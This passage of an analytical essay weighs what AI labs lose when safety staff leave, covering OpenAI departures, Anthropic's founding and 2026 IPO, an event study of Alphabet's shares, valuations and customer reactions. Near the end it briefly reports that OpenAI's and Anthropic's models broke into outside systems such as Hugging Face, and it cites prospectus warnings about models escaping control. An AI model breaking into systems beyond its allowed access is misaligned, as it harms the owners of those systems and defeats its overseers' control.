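Neither dataset separates safety staff from everyone else. The only count for OpenAI is an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who had refused to sign its exit agreement. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence and about 16 were left by August 2024. The departures included John Schulman, a co-founder. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and people were "individually giving up".

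If the count is right, OpenAI lost nearly half of this group within months, while it kept two thirds of its recent hires over two years. Safety concerns therefore probably explain many of the group's departures. But Kokotajlo admitted that he didn't know everyone's reasons, and he was openly criticizing the company by then. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

Fourteen people are too few to explain why thousands of engineers moved. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anyone choosing an employer mainly for its safety reputation would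 be unlikely to pick Meta, which had closed two of its responsibility teams.

One of the reasons overlaps with the Gebru affair. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold some back for six months. The new rules made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that DeepMind's hiring got worse over the same period, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. But DeepMind also started asking its scientists to build products at that time, and a former engineer complained to Nolan about that.

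DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa over 2022 and 2023, but its share has since fallen to 18.6%. The timing makes it hard to blame the firings of 2020 and 2021 for this fall. In the second quarter of 2023, more than two years after Google fired Mitchell, DeepMind was still hiring about twelve people for each one who left. DeepMind was separate from Gebru's old laboratory until April 2023, so recruits may not have held Google's treatment of her against it, but these figures show no sign of a lasting boycott.

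At Anthropic, it is almost impossible to separate safety from money as reasons for staff to stay. TechRepublic reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not match the enormous salaries Meta offered, yet most staff stayed. They may have believed in the company's mission, but they also held shares that were rising very fast. OpenAI's shares were rising quickly too, and it still kept fewer people, which suggests that equity isn't the whole explanation. Safety, better management or a more successful product could explain the rest.

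### The rival that OpenAI's leavers built

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Amodei's departure became public in December 2020, the same month Google removed Gebru. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed, nobody organised a petition, and no lawmaker is known to have asked OpenAI for an explanation.

With this group, OpenAI lost some of the people who had built its best model as well as safety and policy staff. Daniela Amodei had been vice-president of safety and policy, and Jack Clark had run policy. Dario Amodei had been vice-president of research, and Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3.

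In a 2023 interview with Fortune, Dario Amodei said Anthropic's founders had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scale alone wasn't enough and models also needed work on safety. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that they had not left OpenAI over its deal with Microsoft, and that it was more productive to pursue one's own vision with people one trusted than to argue with someone else's. So safety was a real part of the disagreement, along with trust in OpenAI's leaders and the wish to be in charge. A founder also has a commercial reason to emphasise safety in hindsight.

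Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, is now the larger company by several measures. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. The share price set on 18 November valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic also received 55% of what businesses spent on connecting language models to their own software, nearly twice OpenAI's share, though OpenAI still led among consumers.

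This is probably the largest cost of any exit. Only the part of Anthropic's revenue that OpenAI would otherwise have earned counts as a cost, and nobody knows how large that part is, but even a very small share would exceed the figure for any other case. If it were 1%, OpenAI would have lost $332 million of revenue in nine months, about 3,500 times the $95,000 in known funding that academics refused from Google.

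Other objections are stronger than the size of the share. OpenAI might have lost the same customers to Google. Anthropic's founders might have left anyway, since even a company that promises more safety work can't easily give several people the final say. And if they had stayed and kept fighting with Sam Altman, OpenAI might have developed its products more slowly. I think Anthropic is probably the most expensive consequence of any exit, but OpenAI lost a group of very able people who wanted to run things differently, including the lead engineer of its main product. Most safety researchers who resign can't take someone in that position with them.

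An OpenAI executive could not have estimated this loss in December 2020 either. ChatGPT was two years from release, and a rival with no product would have seemed a modest threat.

### Other new companies

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company has a more direct link to safety, because its founders said that its single goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence. In April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had nothing to sell and so had not yet taken any customers from OpenAI.

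It is unclear whether Sutskever left OpenAI over safety, despite the name of his next company, Safe Superintelligence. He had helped to remove Altman in 2023, which must have made staying difficult. In his farewell message he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and unlike Jan Leike, he did not publicly accuse the company of neglecting safety.

Senior researchers also start rival companies for reasons unrelated to safety. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left to start Ineffable Intelligence. Nolan reports that the company was worth $5.1 billion after its first large funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, who had defended Google's handling of Gebru's exit, left the company and started Discovery Loop with three colleagues. When funding is this easy to raise, some of the people who leave over safety would probably have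 started companies eventually anyway.

Founding a safer rival can also recreate the original problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". They hoped to build powerful AI more responsibly than anyone else would. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, includes a summary of harsher criticism of the company. The critics argued that Anthropic had quietly weakened its safety commitments and was really developing AI for commercial and strategic reasons. They urged staff and applicants to demand stronger governance or reconsider working on its models. If recruits took that advice, Anthropic would have more to lose than most companies, because it has relied heavily on its reputation for safety to attract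 them.

### Whether Alphabet's share price moved

Investors react faster than recruits. In an event study, the "abnormal return" on a share is the part of its movement that the market doesn't explain:

A = R − (a + b × M)

R is the share's return on the day, and M is the market's return. The number a is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and b is how strongly the share follows the market. Both are estimated from earlier months.

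Google ended Gebru's employment on 2 December 2020, and she tweeted about it that evening, after the New York market had closed. The next day, when investors could first react, Alphabet's class A shares fell 0.17%, from $1,824.97 to $1,821.84. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.06%, from 3,669.01 (Schaeffer's Research, *S&P 500 Logs Second-Straight Record Close*, 2020) to 3,666.72 (Minot Daily News, *Late stumble leaves S&P 500 just short of a record high*, 2020).

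To keep the sum simple, assume that Alphabet normally moves one for one with the market, so that a is 0 and b is 1:

A = −0.17% − (−0.06%) = −0.11%

Alphabet was worth about $1.2 trillion, so the abnormal fall of 0.11% came to roughly $1.3 billion. We have no reason to think that removing one researcher caused it. Alphabet's shares move a little every day for reasons unrelated to the index. If those movements typically measured about 1.3% in 2020, which is plausible, the fall was less than a tenth the size of a typical daily movement.

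An effect usually has to be about twice the size of the noise to count as statistically significant. Here that means a fall of about 2.5% in Alphabet's share price, or some $31 billion in market value. Replacing every Google employee who signed the letter supporting Gebru would have cost $1.35 billion, so an event study would not have detected that loss even if investors had fully priced it in. A researcher would need about 650 similar firings to distinguish an average effect of 0.1% from zero.

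Measuring over a longer period doesn't help much. Investors might have needed several days to see how serious the protest was, but over three days the noise grows, and the smallest detectable loss rises to more than $50 billion. The labour board's complaint against Google also came out on 2 December, so even a large fall would have had two possible causes.

The study can rule out a disastrous loss, at least on the first day, but it can't distinguish no loss from a loss of a few billion dollars. According to Macrotrends' historical share prices, Alphabet's shares rose 65% over 2021, the year Google fired Mitchell and lost its conference sponsorship. That rise doesn't show whether those events affected the price.

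### OpenAI's valuations

OpenAI has no daily share price. It does have occasional funding rounds and share sales, and these can be set beside its exits:

| Date | Valuation | Exits in the preceding months |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $86 billion | None comparable, but the board's failed attempt to remove Altman |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | Sutskever, Leike and other safety researchers resigned |
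| March 2025 | $300 billion | Miles Brundage left and OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | Zoë Hitzig resigned and OpenAI closed the mission alignment team |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Johannes Heidecke left, OpenAI fired three safety researchers and David Robinson resigned |

The valuation rose more than fourteenfold in under three years. It might have risen further without the exits, but investors who knew about the May 2024 resignations paid nearly twice as much in October as others had in February, so they can't have considered the loss of those researchers very serious.

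OpenAI's funding round in the autumn of 2026 is the only one that went noticeably badly. AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026) reports that OpenAI first discussed a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered it to $1.25 trillion. News of the cut came in late October, three weeks after the firings. OpenAI had also hoped to raise up to $30 billion, which *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) describes as a bridge to a public share offering. By early November it had raised $11 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

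*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) attributes the $150 billion shortfall in the money raised to some investors reducing their commitments. They did so in a week when AI shares fell sharply because the market doubted that spending on data centres and chips would pay off. The article doesn't mention the firing of three safety researchers, so it offers no evidence that the firings contributed to the shortfall.

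Anthropic is a useful comparison because it faced the same market and hadn't fired the three researchers. EconoTimes reports that people had earlier expected it to go public at $2 trillion. Its actual valuation was $1.5 trillion, 25% lower, while OpenAI's was 11% below what it first sought. I wouldn't make much of the difference between those percentages, because one is measured from an early expectation and the other from a figure in negotiations. But Anthropic's shortfall shows that OpenAI could have fallen short that autumn without a scandal.

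### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe the risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words on risk in it, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, summarises the unusual disclosures in the filing. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people at the company shared this concern. It also said that its models were doing more of its safety research, and that it might become less able to measure whether they behaved as intended. It listed its chief executive's reputation as another risk.

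These disclosures are candid, but they also protect the company. In the cases Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues studied, investors punished firms that had deceived them. If a safety researcher resigns from Anthropic next year and warns that its models could escape control, shareholders can't easily say they weren't told. They would have a stronger complaint if the researcher revealed that the company had misreported a test.

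In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took a less favorable view of the document, arguing that it mentions the danger to humanity only briefly and makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to accept real costs for safety, which may be what investors wanted to hear. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that a safety failure could damage business customers' trust, but also advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would delay products or limit what the company could earn from its best models.

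Coxon resigned about ten weeks before the shares went on sale, and colleagues supported him with comments that were awkward for a company preparing to sell shares. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Samuel Marks, another safety lead, said commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead.

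Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares for between $70 and $78 each, but then announced a sale of 980 million at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Such strong demand makes it hard to believe that the warnings had a large effect on the price, though they may have had a small one.

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set the price, critics published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". They wrote that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised the statement. According to The Next Web, the organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop commitments to pause unilaterally. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to develop faster.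 The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

The statement was about the company's conduct and did not depend on anyone's departure, so any harm it did would not strictly be a result of an exit. Little harm was visible. The shares traded at roughly $82 about a week later, a dollar below the offer price, and above $110 on 1 December. EconoTimes links that rise to the period when large share indexes were adding Anthropic, which obliges some funds to buy the shares. At $110 a share, the company was worth about $2 trillion, roughly what people had originally hoped for.

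### Whether customers left over an exit

Twitter's advertisers are the clearest case of customers leaving after a company dismissed an ethics team, but they were worried about abusive posts appearing beside their advertisements. The most visible customer protest against OpenAI was unrelated to staff departures.

In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected to a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee supporting Donald Trump, and to US immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. The campaign grew much bigger at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon shortly after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, found that removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295% in one day.

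The 295% rise in app removals was a sharp reaction, but it doesn't measure how many subscribers OpenAI lost. If 1,000 people remove an app on a normal day, a 295% rise means 3,950 removals, and some of those people will never have paid for the app or will reinstall it. OpenAI raised $122 billion the following month. Hitzig had also resigned in February, over advertising in ChatGPT, and perhaps a few people cancelled because of her essay. The organisers' reasons were political and military, so the campaign shows that consumers can react quickly to what a company does, but not that they care who leaves it.

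Business customers buy far more, and their choices seem to follow the quality of the models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by the company's standards. The explanation offered was that users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's new Astra. In the same quarter, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic also had to disclose break-ins by its own models, so cautious customers had no obvious alternative. But buyers who cared a great deal about safety would be unlikely to have become more enthusiastic about OpenAI that summer.

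EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. OpenAI fired the three researchers at around the start of this period. Google and Anthropic were also releasing strong new models in those months, and no customer is known to have cited the firings. Renewals are still worth watching, because business customers might decline to renew over several quarters without publicly cancelling.

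The US government is the largest customer known to have left an AI company over safety. It left because Anthropic would not relax its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that, however the case ended, other customers might delay purchases, not buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts.
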